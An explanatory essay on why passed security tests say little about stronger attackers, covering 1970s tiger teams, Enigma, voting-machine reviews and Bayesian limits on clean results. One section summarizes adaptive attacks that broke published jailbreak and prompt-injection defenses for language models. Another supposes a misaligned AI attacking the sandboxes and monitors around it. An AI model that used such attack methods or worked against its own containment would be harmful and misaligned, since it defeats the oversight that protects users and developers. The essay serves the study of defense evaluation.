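# The assurance gap in security testing: what weaker testers can show about stronger attackers

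## What a security test is and what it leaves open

Security testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find the ways in before an enemy does. Banks, armed forces and software companies hire people to break into their networks, and AI developers hire people to coax forbidden outputs from their models. The owner fixes what the testers find and then usually trusts the system more, but how much more trust is justified depends on who attacks it next.

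Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system can resist attack. A strong system has poor assurance if nobody has examined it. A weak system can still pass many tests, and later attackers may have more skill and time than the testers had. The assurance gap is the difference between the attackers a test gives evidence about and the attackers the defense must face.

### The basic terms, on one file server

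An office might have a file server, a computer that stores documents for its forty employees. Each employee has a login and a private folder. Only two employees may open the payroll folder. That rule is a security property, meaning that it must hold whatever the users do.

Whether the server is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. The attacker might be a curious employee with an ordinary login and a few free evenings who wants to see the salaries, or a foreign intelligence service that wants everything on the server. The same server can be secure against the employee but vulnerable to the intelligence service.

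A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break a security property. For example, suppose the server checks whether a user may read the file with a given name, then opens the file with that name. A user can request their own file and, between the two steps, replace it with a link to the payroll file, which the server then sends them. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities, such as a script that repeats this swap until the timing is right.

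To look for such things, the company might buy a penetration test, an authorized, time-limited attempt to break in. Two consultants get two weeks to try obvious passwords, published flaws in that version of the software, and requests for files outside the user's own folder. They may also use fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of generated inputs (overlong names, stray symbols, half-finished requests) and watches for a crash. A tester's reach is the set of vulnerabilities the tester has a real chance of finding with the time and access allowed. The swap is outside the fuzzer's reach because it crashes nothing and every request in it is well formed, so a fuzzer could send a billion odd requests and still miss it.

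What a security test can find depends as much on the testers' access as on their method. With black-box access, testers see only the system's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, they can see all of its internals, such as source code or, for an AI model, its weights (the numbers set during training). A consultant who reads the server's code may notice the two separate steps within minutes, while one who can only send requests might never think to look for them.

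A red team is a group, human or automated, that plays the attacker against a defense. According to CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, the name comes from American war games in which a blue team faced an enemy red team. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) defines the exercise by its imitation of a realistic adversary. But red teams agree with the owner on rules of engagement, which limit what they may touch. Real attackers aren't bound by these rules and go for the weakest point, which for the payroll folder may be a backup disk in an unlocked cupboard.

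Teams also tend to test what they know. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about conventional cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. No team in the cyber papers exploited an AI component, and the AI teams reported none of the scanning and conventional exploitation that cyber teams do. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, but most AI products contain both AI and conventional components, and an intruder can get in through either.

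### Why a passed test means less than it does for a bridge

Engineers can learn a lot about a bridge by driving heavy trucks over it. The load from the trucks is not aimed at a weak bolt. In reliability testing generally, a low failure rate in the trial predicts a low failure rate in later use if the trial resembles that use.

An attacker breaks that link between trial and use by choosing which requests to send. Suppose one request in a billion triggers a fault in the file server. At a million requests a day, ordinary use triggers the fault about once in three years, so an engineer who cares only about reliability may reasonably leave it unfixed. But an attacker who knows which request triggers the fault will send that request first.

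*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, found that the controls on commercial computers existed to contain accidents, because their designers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic. According to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), most systems of the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones. Anderson therefore rejects the inference that a shared computer must be secure because it already has to protect its users from one another's buggy programs.

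A claim such as "No user can read the payroll without permission" also poses a logical difficulty, because it covers every possible sequence of requests. One working exploit refutes it, but even after a million failed attempts, an untried sequence might still work. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put it, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all, and success amounts to a proof.

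That exception is useless for the file server because a 100-byte request can take more than 10^240 forms, and an attack may need several requests in the right order. Schell (1979) remarked in *Computer Security* that exhaustively testing a whole computer would take longer than the sun will last.

So testers sample possible attacks, and they often get a clean result, meaning that no attack they tried succeeded. A clean result gives information about those attacks. CSET describes red-team results for AI models as a snapshot of outcomes under specific conditions, and complains that people often read them as a guarantee.

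### "Penetrate and patch" in the 1970s

The US military faced this problem early. The Air Force wanted single computers to serve users with different security clearances, because keeping those users apart cost about $100 million a year by Anderson's estimate. On many of these machines users wrote and ran their own programs, so a hostile user could attack from inside. To find out whether the machines could resist such attacks, the military sent in "tiger teams", the forerunners of today's red teams.

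Schell, an Air Force officer who served on several of the teams, reports that they found serious weaknesses within hours or days in every case he worked on. On one IBM system that held sensitive procurement data, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. GCOS, a General Electric system used in the Pentagon, left a copy of its passwords in memory where a user could print them. Another organization then put substantial effort into fixing essentially the same system, and the team bypassed the fixes.

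Anderson reports that in one such repair, the user and the manufacturer made more than 250 changes to a large system after a successful penetration, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work, so the repair took more than 500 times as much work as the second break-in.

Multics, a shared operating system, was a harder target. Its designers had made security a primary goal from the beginning, and Schell thought its design was the best he had seen. He and Paul Karger evaluated it for the Air Force in a report published in 1974. The team found several flaws. One was much like the file server's, in that a user could change a request after Multics had checked it but before Multics carried it out. Honeywell, the manufacturer, produced a new machine that corrected every flaw the team had reported, but the team broke into it through a flaw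 that the corrections had introduced.

They also planted trap doors, hidden instructions that let an intruder past the security checks. Schell describes one that was fewer than ten instructions long, in a system of 100,000 instructions, and worked only for someone who knew its password. Honeywell could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. Another reached the Air Force's Multics machine in the Pentagon through Honeywell's normal distribution. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell recall that they had hinted at it in their 1974 report, but that it went unnoticed for roughly another year. It was discovered when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

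Anderson concluded from cases like these that patching known faults, without a better technical foundation, was "futile" for a machine shared across clearance levels. A tiger team could reveal flaws, but if it failed, the security state of the system was "unknown". Schell gave reasons why the work never seemed to finish. New penetrators tended to find new holes after earlier teams had found all they could. The original holes came from oversights in difficult designs, so the repairs were likely to contain them too. And the designer had to find every hole, while the enemy needed only one. He called the Air Force fortunate that its computers were so weak, because the greater danger would come when tiger teams began to fail and people took the failure as proof of security.

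These sources are not independent. Schell managed the project that commissioned Anderson's study, evaluated Multics with Karger, and wrote the 1979 article after the Air Force had cancelled the alternative he favored, a "security kernel" small enough to analyze completely. The record shows that repeated repairs did not secure those particular systems, but it is weaker support for the view that repair can never secure a system against its likely attackers.

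Others at the time viewed penetration testing more favorably. Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, broke into a major shared operating system and described penetration testing as a cost-effective tool until better designs became available. Karger and Schell grant that it finds some vulnerabilities for repair, and one of them worked for an ethical hacking group when they wrote. But they reject the inference that a system has no vulnerabilities when a test finds none, writing that a team's failure "only indicates that the team failed to find any."

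### Effort, information and ideas

A real attacker can exceed the tester in three ways. The most obvious is effort. Two consultants spend two weeks on the file server, while a criminal group may spend two years. Much of that work can happen where the defender can't see it. Karger and Schell, for example, debugged their attacks on a duplicate Multics machine before using them on the one at MIT. But as long as the attacker uses the same methods as the testers, the only difference is the amount of work. The testers can record how their rate of discovery falls over time, and the owner can pay for more hours.

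An attacker may also have more information, such as the source code, a stolen password or a former employee's knowledge of the system. Owners can narrow this difference by giving testers white-box access, but even then testers may miss a trap door. If a hidden function responds only to a random 128-bit key, a tester who makes a billion guesses a second would need around 10^22 years to try every key. Reading the code offers a better chance, but Honeywell knew what it was looking for and still did not find the trap door. Karger and Schell call authorized hacking "utterly useless" against malicious software with a secret trigger.

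The hard case is an attacker who has ideas the tester lacks. A tester could read all the file server's code, find every line correct, and never consider what a user might do while the program is between two lines. More time would not help much, and the tester already has all the information.

Whole professions can share such a blind spot. Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors disclosed in 2018, lets a program infer secrets from traces of work the processor did in advance and then discarded. Processors had worked ahead in this way since the 1990s, and for most of that time a tester with the file server's complete source code and no deadline would have reported a clean result on a vulnerable machine. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre as an example of a vulnerability with no general patch.

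Schell's remark that new teams find new holes supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it seems to. The new teams may have had new ideas, or they may only have looked in places that earlier teams ran out of time to examine.

A system's owner can pay for more hours of testing and give the testers documents, but no one can give them an idea for an attack without having thought of it first. The test report won't show that an idea was missing, because a clean result looks the same whether the flaw is absent or the tester never thought of it.

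The extreme version of this problem arises in AI, where researchers worry about misaligned systems, ones that act in ways their developers did not intend. Many plans for using powerful AI safely rely on defenses around it, such as sandboxes that confine a program, monitors that check its actions, and limits on the files it may open. The attacker is then the AI itself. Sinha and colleagues note that this is far from existing threat models in cybersecurity, where the closest parallel is the malicious insider.

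A superintelligence, an AI more capable than the best human experts in every field, would outdo the people testing a defense in effort and, above all, in ideas. Some people conclude that it would get through any defense humans build. Others answer that intelligence does not help anyone guess a random key, and that a program without flaws has nothing to exploit. Until a superintelligence exists, the owner of a defense has only the results of weaker testers to go on. What, if anything, can the owner claim about a stronger attacker from those results?

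## Defenses that passed their own tests and then fell

Sometimes a stronger attacker appears after a defense has been tested, and anyone can then compare the test results with how the defense did against that attacker. The most thorough such comparison concerns language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and automated assistants.

### Twelve defenses for language models

People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for someone else. For example, an attacker might try to make an AI office assistant send its user's private files to a stranger.

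Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defenses against these two problems. Some only add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks or add a filter that scans for them. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if it repeats the same action, since that action probably came from the untrusted text.

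In their own tests, most of the designers reported a near-zero attack success rate (the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker succeeds). They had typically replayed fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defense.

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that someone designs or adjusts for the particular defense. Each attack ran in a loop: propose an input, score how close it came, keep the best attempts and revise them. They built the loop in four ways:

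- The gradient attack calculates from the model's internals which changes of wording would push it toward the forbidden output. The team found this unreliable on text and used it against only one defense.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model proposes an input, sees the result and its score, and tries again, for five rounds. Training then adjusts that model's weights to favor whatever scored well. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
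- The search attack has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, up to 800 times per test case.
- The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defenses. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a defense that tunes the wording of the model's instructions, and in 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, stock attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search attack 96%. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, success rates were as low as 1% with stock attacks but above 95% with the search attack.

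Those low starting figures depended heavily on the underlying model. The table gives the share of test cases in which each attack succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, for two of the four models that Nasr and colleagues tested.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, stock attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
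| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The stock attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A designer who tested PromptGuard against that attack on that model would have recorded a perfect score, although the search attack succeeded just as often with PromptGuard as without it.

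The human competitors collectively broke all 29 setups that both they and the search attack tried, while the search attack broke 69% of them. Yet most individual submissions failed. Against Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, only about 0.2% of the competitors' submissions succeeded. If every submission had that chance independently, a test of 100 submissions would have found no successful attack about four times in five.

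### From the first attempt to the fifteenth

A later benchmark measures how much adaptation helps an attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three language models play both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or scoring a vendor honestly. The attacker got up to 15 attempts and could see how the defender had responded to each. On the first attempt, it succeeded in 0% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth, it had succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and the overall success rate was still rising when the battles stopped.

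On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave every attacker up to 15 attempts but let only some remember their earlier ones. The attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles and those without won none, so extra attempts alone do not explain the rise.

When replayed, the inputs from 62 successful battles worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against the other models. Old attacks are therefore a poor test of a new model, because most fail even where a fresh attack would succeed.

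The defender in these battles had no memory of earlier attempts. In a separate comparison, giving the defender memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%, so the main figures may overstate the danger to a product that can recognize a persistent attacker.

### The same story with pictures

The same thing had happened before with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. About a decade earlier, researchers had found that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier label a picture as almost anything. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* shows an altered picture of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Researchers proposed defenses, but many of them were soon broken. In 2017, Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures. A year later, they and Anish Athalye tested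 nine defenses from a single conference and broke six completely and one partly. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others broke another batch in 2020.

Carlini demonstrates the failure of one defense from a paper at a leading security conference. The standard attack on a classifier follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the picture increase the classifier's error fastest. When Carlini ran the defense's own test code, the classifier's accuracy went up under attack, from 92% to nearly 100%. The paper offered an explanation for this odd result. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

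These failures occurred on a problem that was easy to test. The attacker could change each pixel only slightly, a wrong label counted as success, and a standard method searched for the worst case automatically. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that testing language models offers none of these advantages. Nobody has a formula for deciding whether an answer is harmful, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. A designer could then put the same judge inside the defense, block every answer it flags, and get a perfect score whatever the attacker does.

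### Enigma

The same gap has appeared outside AI, with much more at stake. In the Second World War, the German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter using rotors and a plugboard. Its makers advertised more than 15 trillion possible substitutions for every letter typed. That many possibilities protect a message only if the enemy has to try them one by one.

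In late 1939, after Germany conquered Poland, its codebreakers found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers. Meyer describes the review that followed in *Der Fall WICHER*, a history that the US National Security Agency has since declassified. The reviewers noticed that operators enciphered the starting position for each message twice and sent the result at the beginning, which in some cases let an eavesdropper recover the key. Exploiting this weakness would take a special deciphering machine or a very long run on punch-card equipment, and the reviewers doubted that the Poles had gone to such trouble. They corrected the procedure, added more plugboard connections and considered the matter closed.

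The Poles had in fact built deciphering machines. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, they passed their methods to Britain and France before the invasion, and the British had their own machines running in 1940. The Allies also had documents from a spy and captured key settings, and they could guess the text of many messages because German units often sent the same message in several ciphers. In November 1944 the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park reported breaking 77% of German air force traffic. Meanwhile, German investigators repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure.

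The German navy had plenty of warnings that Enigma was insecure. In early August 1943 Allied forces appeared at every U-boat rendezvous at sea, and that month an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading orders to the U-boats. Meyer relates that the navy preferred to blame radar and treason. In 1944 the Germans finally assigned a young lieutenant named Frowein to study the machine's security. Within a few months he showed that an enemy could recover the key from 50 letters of guessed text, but the resulting orders to change the rotors came too late.

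### California's voting machines

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a new review of voting systems that the state had already certified. Documents her office gave the reviewers show that independent laboratories and the state had both tested voting systems before. This time, teams led by University of California scientists tried to break three of the systems. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) records that they could compromise all three.

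Other teams read the source code. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, had a little over six weeks to examine more than 800,000 lines, so they looked only at the parts most important to security. They found that a poll worker with access to a results cartridge could change its recorded votes before officials counted them. The secret keys that protected results were built into the software and apparently identical in every machine the company shipped, so anyone who extracted them from one machine, in California or elsewhere, would have the keys for every California county that used the system. A study for Alameda County had reported some of the weaknesses the year before.

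Critics called the red-team tests unrealistic because the teams ignored the locks, seals and counting procedures that counties use. Matt Blaze, who led the Sequoia code review, replied that the attacks worked because the built-in protections failed. Both points are valid. Blaze and colleagues say the practical danger depends on each county's procedures, which they did not examine, but the review showed that the software could not protect an election by itself. Bowen withdrew the systems' approval, then restored it under stricter conditions.

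California's voting machine review could have produced a false pass. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security writer Bruce Schneier notes that the red teams received some documents only a week before the deadline and never received some of the software. He warns that if the machines had been somewhat better, the state might have announced that they had survived vigorous testing, and manufacturers would have learned that stalling could help them pass.

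### What the attackers had that the testers lacked

New ideas played a smaller part in these failures than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks their search program had invented and noticed no strategy completely new to the research literature or the internet. The voting software had ordinary programming errors, and Carlini's attack differed from the defenders' by one character. The Polish mathematicians did have original ideas, but the German reviewers identified the weakness in the message procedure once they looked for one, and Frowein found another method of attack.

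Unknown techniques can defeat well-tested systems, but such cases make up a small part of this record. In one of them, the makers of the Flame spyware forged a Microsoft certificate by attacking the hash function MD5 in a way that no public researcher had described.

Testing with stock attacks explains most of the language-model failures. The number of attempts also mattered, but the designers could have made as many as the successful searches usually took. When the search attack beat Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 14 attempts. For MELON on GPT-5 Mini, the hardest combination to break, the median successful search took 110.

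Better information helped some attackers. The search attack beat MELON in 76% of cases on one model without any information about how the defense worked, and in 95% once the team supplied the details. The California reviewers had the source code. In Germany, the military already had the missing information. Meyer reports that an army officer kept the Polish papers from the head of the high command's cipher service because the two were on bad terms, and that the navy apparently never learned of the Polish decrypts.

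Many of the testers also had reasons to want the defenses to pass. The designers of a defense usually run its tests, and a paper about a defense that failed is hard to publish. The head of the German cipher service had worked on Enigma's plugboard in the 1920s, and after the war he still would not accept as fact that the Poles had broken the machine. Motives are hard to prove, but in several of these cases the people responsible attributed an awkward result, such as accuracy that rose under attack or warships waiting at a secret meeting point, to something other than a weakness in the defense. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* concludes that the German navy's investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously.

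Meyer judges the Germans less harshly and takes their actions from 1943 as evidence of growing suspicion. They kept their most secret orders off the radio where they could, spread their traffic over many more keys and studied new machines. But they mostly suspected that someone was betraying the keys, and their measures against traitors left the machine itself in service.

Most of the attackers in these cases were competent people using methods that the testers could have used. The cases are strong evidence of a gap between a determined attacker and a tester who is careless or has a stake in the result. They are weaker evidence about an attacker whose ideas no human tester would have had, because hardly any of these attackers needed such ideas.

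### Why the list gives no failure rate

Published attacks can overstate how often defenses fail, even when the record is twelve broken out of twelve, because people who break a defense publish the attack, while people who try and fail usually have nothing to write about. Suppose attackers take on 100 defenses, break 20 and publish only those. Readers will see 20 successes in 20 attacks, even though 80 of the defenses held.

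Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defenses because they were well known and covered a range of techniques, not at random. They say they did not aim to evaluate defenses fully or compare them. They also left out one family of defenses because their attack was bound to fail against it in most of the test cases.

Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction, because spies and criminals who break a defense have good reason to keep quiet. Ratcliff recounts that in 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, argued that the Enigma machine must have been secure because the Allies would never have stayed silent about breaking it. The British government did not admit until 1974 that it had read Enigma. The public list of failures therefore leaves out both the defenses that held and the ones that fell in secret, and nobody knows which group is larger.

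Better evidence comes from groups of defenses that someone chose before knowing how they would fare. The nine image defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined come close, since all came from new papers at one conference, and seven failed at least partly. In California's review, all three voting systems failed. ABC News' *California Report Slams E-Voting System Security* reports that a fourth manufacturer gave access so late that its system missed the main review. Passing the usual tests therefore seems to have meant little in those two fields at those times. The samples are too small, and the fields too troubled, to give a failure rate for bank networks or office file servers.

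### Defenses that held

Some defenses did survive, though the record is often hard to interpret. The Germans captured several British Typex cipher machines at Dunkirk, without the rotors, and never broke the cipher. According to Meyer, German codebreakers later justified this failure by saying that Enigma was unreadable. Their misplaced confidence in their own machine may therefore have discouraged them from trying very hard to break the British one.

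Six of the 21 scenarios in Jain and colleagues' benchmark had no successful attacks in 45 battles each. The attackers were strong models, but they had only 15 attempts per battle and sometimes refused to attack. Jain and colleagues warn against treating zero successes in a small sample as a guarantee.

Several combinations of defense and model in the table above held in roughly half of the test cases. One was Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, though much of that resistance came from the model itself, which resisted a quarter of the attacks with no defense. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. Most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so longer searches might not be enough, and they suggest running several in parallel. PIGuard also held up better than the other filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only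 39% of AgentDojo's tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

One image defense has lasted since 2018. During training, an attack program searches for the most damaging small change to each picture, so the classifier keeps learning from fresh attacks on itself rather than from the fixed set of altered pictures used in ordinary training against attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did not break it, and Nasr and colleagues still describe its robustness as meaningful, though only for the kind of change that the attack program searched for. Even for that kind of change, the best accuracy under a standard strong attack from 2020 had barely risen four years later, when Carlini plotted it, and researchers had by then written more than 9,000 papers on the problem.

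The defenses that Nasr and colleagues left out work differently. In a "plan-then-execute" system such as CaMeL, the assistant decides which actions to take from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted text. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the plan contains no step that sends a file, and nothing in the email can add one. Five of the paper's fourteen authors had also worked on CaMeL, so they were not neutral judges of it, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves. The protection applies only to the extent that the plan can be fixed in advance. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, the email's author chooses the actions.

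## How far a clean test result should change belief

Suppose two consultants test the office file server and find no flaws. The owner should now think a flaw is less likely than before, but how much less depends on how likely the consultants were to find a flaw if one existed.

### The chance of missing a flaw

One flaw the consultants might well find, the folder flaw, is that the server sends a file from outside the user's folder if the request spells the file's name in a certain odd way. The consultants would find this flaw at a rate of r discoveries per hour. If r is 0.05, finding it takes 20 hours on average.

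We can divide the test into short intervals of d hours each. In any one interval the consultants find the flaw with probability about rd, so they miss it with probability 1 − rd. To miss it for t hours, they have to miss it in all t/d intervals, which has probability (1 − rd)^(t/d). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rt. After 60 hours, rt is 3 and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so the consultants would miss the flaw about one time in twenty.

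The formula assumes that the rate stays constant. Engineers often assume this about accidental failures, and Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether it also holds for attacks. They measured effort instead of hours, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort can include money, skill and practice on another machine.

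Some experimental evidence supports a constant rate. *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996) reports an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers recorded their activity. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson concluded from data of this kind that attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. During the standard attacks, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as a constant rate would produce. Jonsson and Olovsson expected few successes once attackers had to invent. The formula therefore has some support when attackers are working through known methods, but hardly any when they are looking for new ones.

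### From a missed flaw to a changed belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the next step. Let p be the probability that the owner gave to the folder flaw before the test, called the prior. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the flaw exists and the consultants missed it, which has probability p × exp(−rt), or the flaw does not exist, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that the flaw exists, given the clean result, is therefore

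p × exp(−rt) / [p × exp(−rt) + 1 − p].

With a prior of 50% and 60 hours of testing, this is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.5), or about 5%.

The server may also have the flaw described earlier, in which a user swaps a file after the server checks it but before the server opens it. Suppose these consultants send requests one at a time and never consider what could happen between the two steps. They then can't find the flaw, so r is zero, exp(−rt) is 1 however long they work, and the posterior equals the prior. An owner who thought there was a 30% chance that the server had this flaw should still think so after the test.

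If the two flaws are independent, the chance that the server has at least one of them falls as follows.

| Hours of clean testing | Folder flaw | Swap | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 20 | 27% | 30% | 49% |
| 60 | 5% | 30% | 33% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |

If the consultants test for 60 hours without finding a flaw, the estimated probability that one exists falls by half. Another 60 hours without a finding lowers it by three percentage points, and no amount of further testing by these consultants would bring it below 30%.

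How much the owner gains from a clean test depends on the attacker. A curious employee who knows only the consultants' methods can use only the folder flaw, so the chance that the employee has a way in falls from 50% to 5%. For an intelligence service that could find either flaw, the chance falls only from 65% to 33%. If the server still has a flaw, there is a 90% chance that it has the swap flaw, up from 46% before the test.

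A clean test can leave belief almost unchanged even when the testers have some chance of finding the flaw. If the consultants would find the swap on average once in 100,000 hours, 60 clean hours lower its probability from 30% to 29.99%.

Owners seldom know which flaws a tester can find. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance of a single flaw but has no idea whether the consultants could find it. The owner therefore gives even odds that it is as easy to find as the folder flaw or as hard as the swap. Sixty hours of testing that find nothing lower the chance of a flaw from 50% to 34%, and endless testing would lower it only to 33%. The limit depends on the share of possible flaws that the tester can't find, which a clean result does not measure.

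### No failures in n attempts

Many tests count attempts instead of hours. If each attempt independently has the same probability f of causing a failure, the probability that n attempts all pass is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent attempts without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

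The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the true risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on a single such series.

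Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how strongly the prior can affect the conclusion. In their example, an established dye for X-ray scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's risk, twelve times the old dye's risk. But a doctor who expected the two dyes to be about equally risky, and thought a risk above 0.75% very unlikely, would end up 95% sure that the new dye's risk was below 0.11%. The standard priors for expressing ignorance also give very different bounds when no event has occurred. Winkler and colleagues recommend stating the prior openly, which for the file server means explaining where the 50% and the 30% came from.

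The rule of three bounds the failure rate only among requests chosen the way the tester chose them, and an attacker chooses differently. A million random requests without a failure put the file server's failure rate on random requests below about 3 in a million. The server could still have a fault that only one random request in a billion would trigger, and an attacker would trigger that fault deliberately.

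### The billion-hour requirement

Even without an attacker, testing cannot show that a system's failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a common requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a system just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

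Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who considers every failure rate equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives this observer a probability of T / (T + t) that the system will run for another t hours without one. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

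An observer may have reasons to trust a program before the test, such as the record of the team that wrote it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how strong those reasons must be for 1,000 clean hours to convince the observer that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds four percentage points. They found the same shortage of evidence when engineers repair each fault as it appears, and they thought that combining test results with a good development record would help only modestly.

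Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed lower limit on the failure rate that testing can support, though people have quoted them as setting one, such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on how much testing someone can do, and faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. But as the number of trials grows, other doubts become the main ones, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers would detect a wrong one.

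### The most a clean benchmark can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to language models. Developers often test a model on a benchmark, here a fixed list of prompts that ask for harmful answers, and count how many it answers. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of such a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that the model is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget. (The odds are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is not.)

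Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model gives them to 0.05%. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. The unsafe model has a 59% chance of getting through all of them without a harmful answer, and the acceptable model has a 77% chance. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe. Someone who gave the model a 50% chance of being unsafe before the test should lower that to about 44%.

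The same 520 prompts are much more informative when harm is common. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability from 50% to about 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A clean result on AdvBench is strong evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred prompts, but almost no evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000, where the probability would drop only from 50% to about 49%.

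Kaur then asks how rare a harm must be for a clean result to fail to halve the odds that the model is unsafe. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, the boundary is a harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, no benchmark within the budget can halve the odds, however varied its prompts are, so Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence. The budget is a judgment about cost, and a developer who could run a million prompts would lower the boundary tenfold. The definition of an acceptable model matters less, since comparing the unsafe model with one that never does harm only halves the boundary, to about 0.7 in 100,000. Kaur does not say which real dangers fall below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of how often models would assist with the worst ones.

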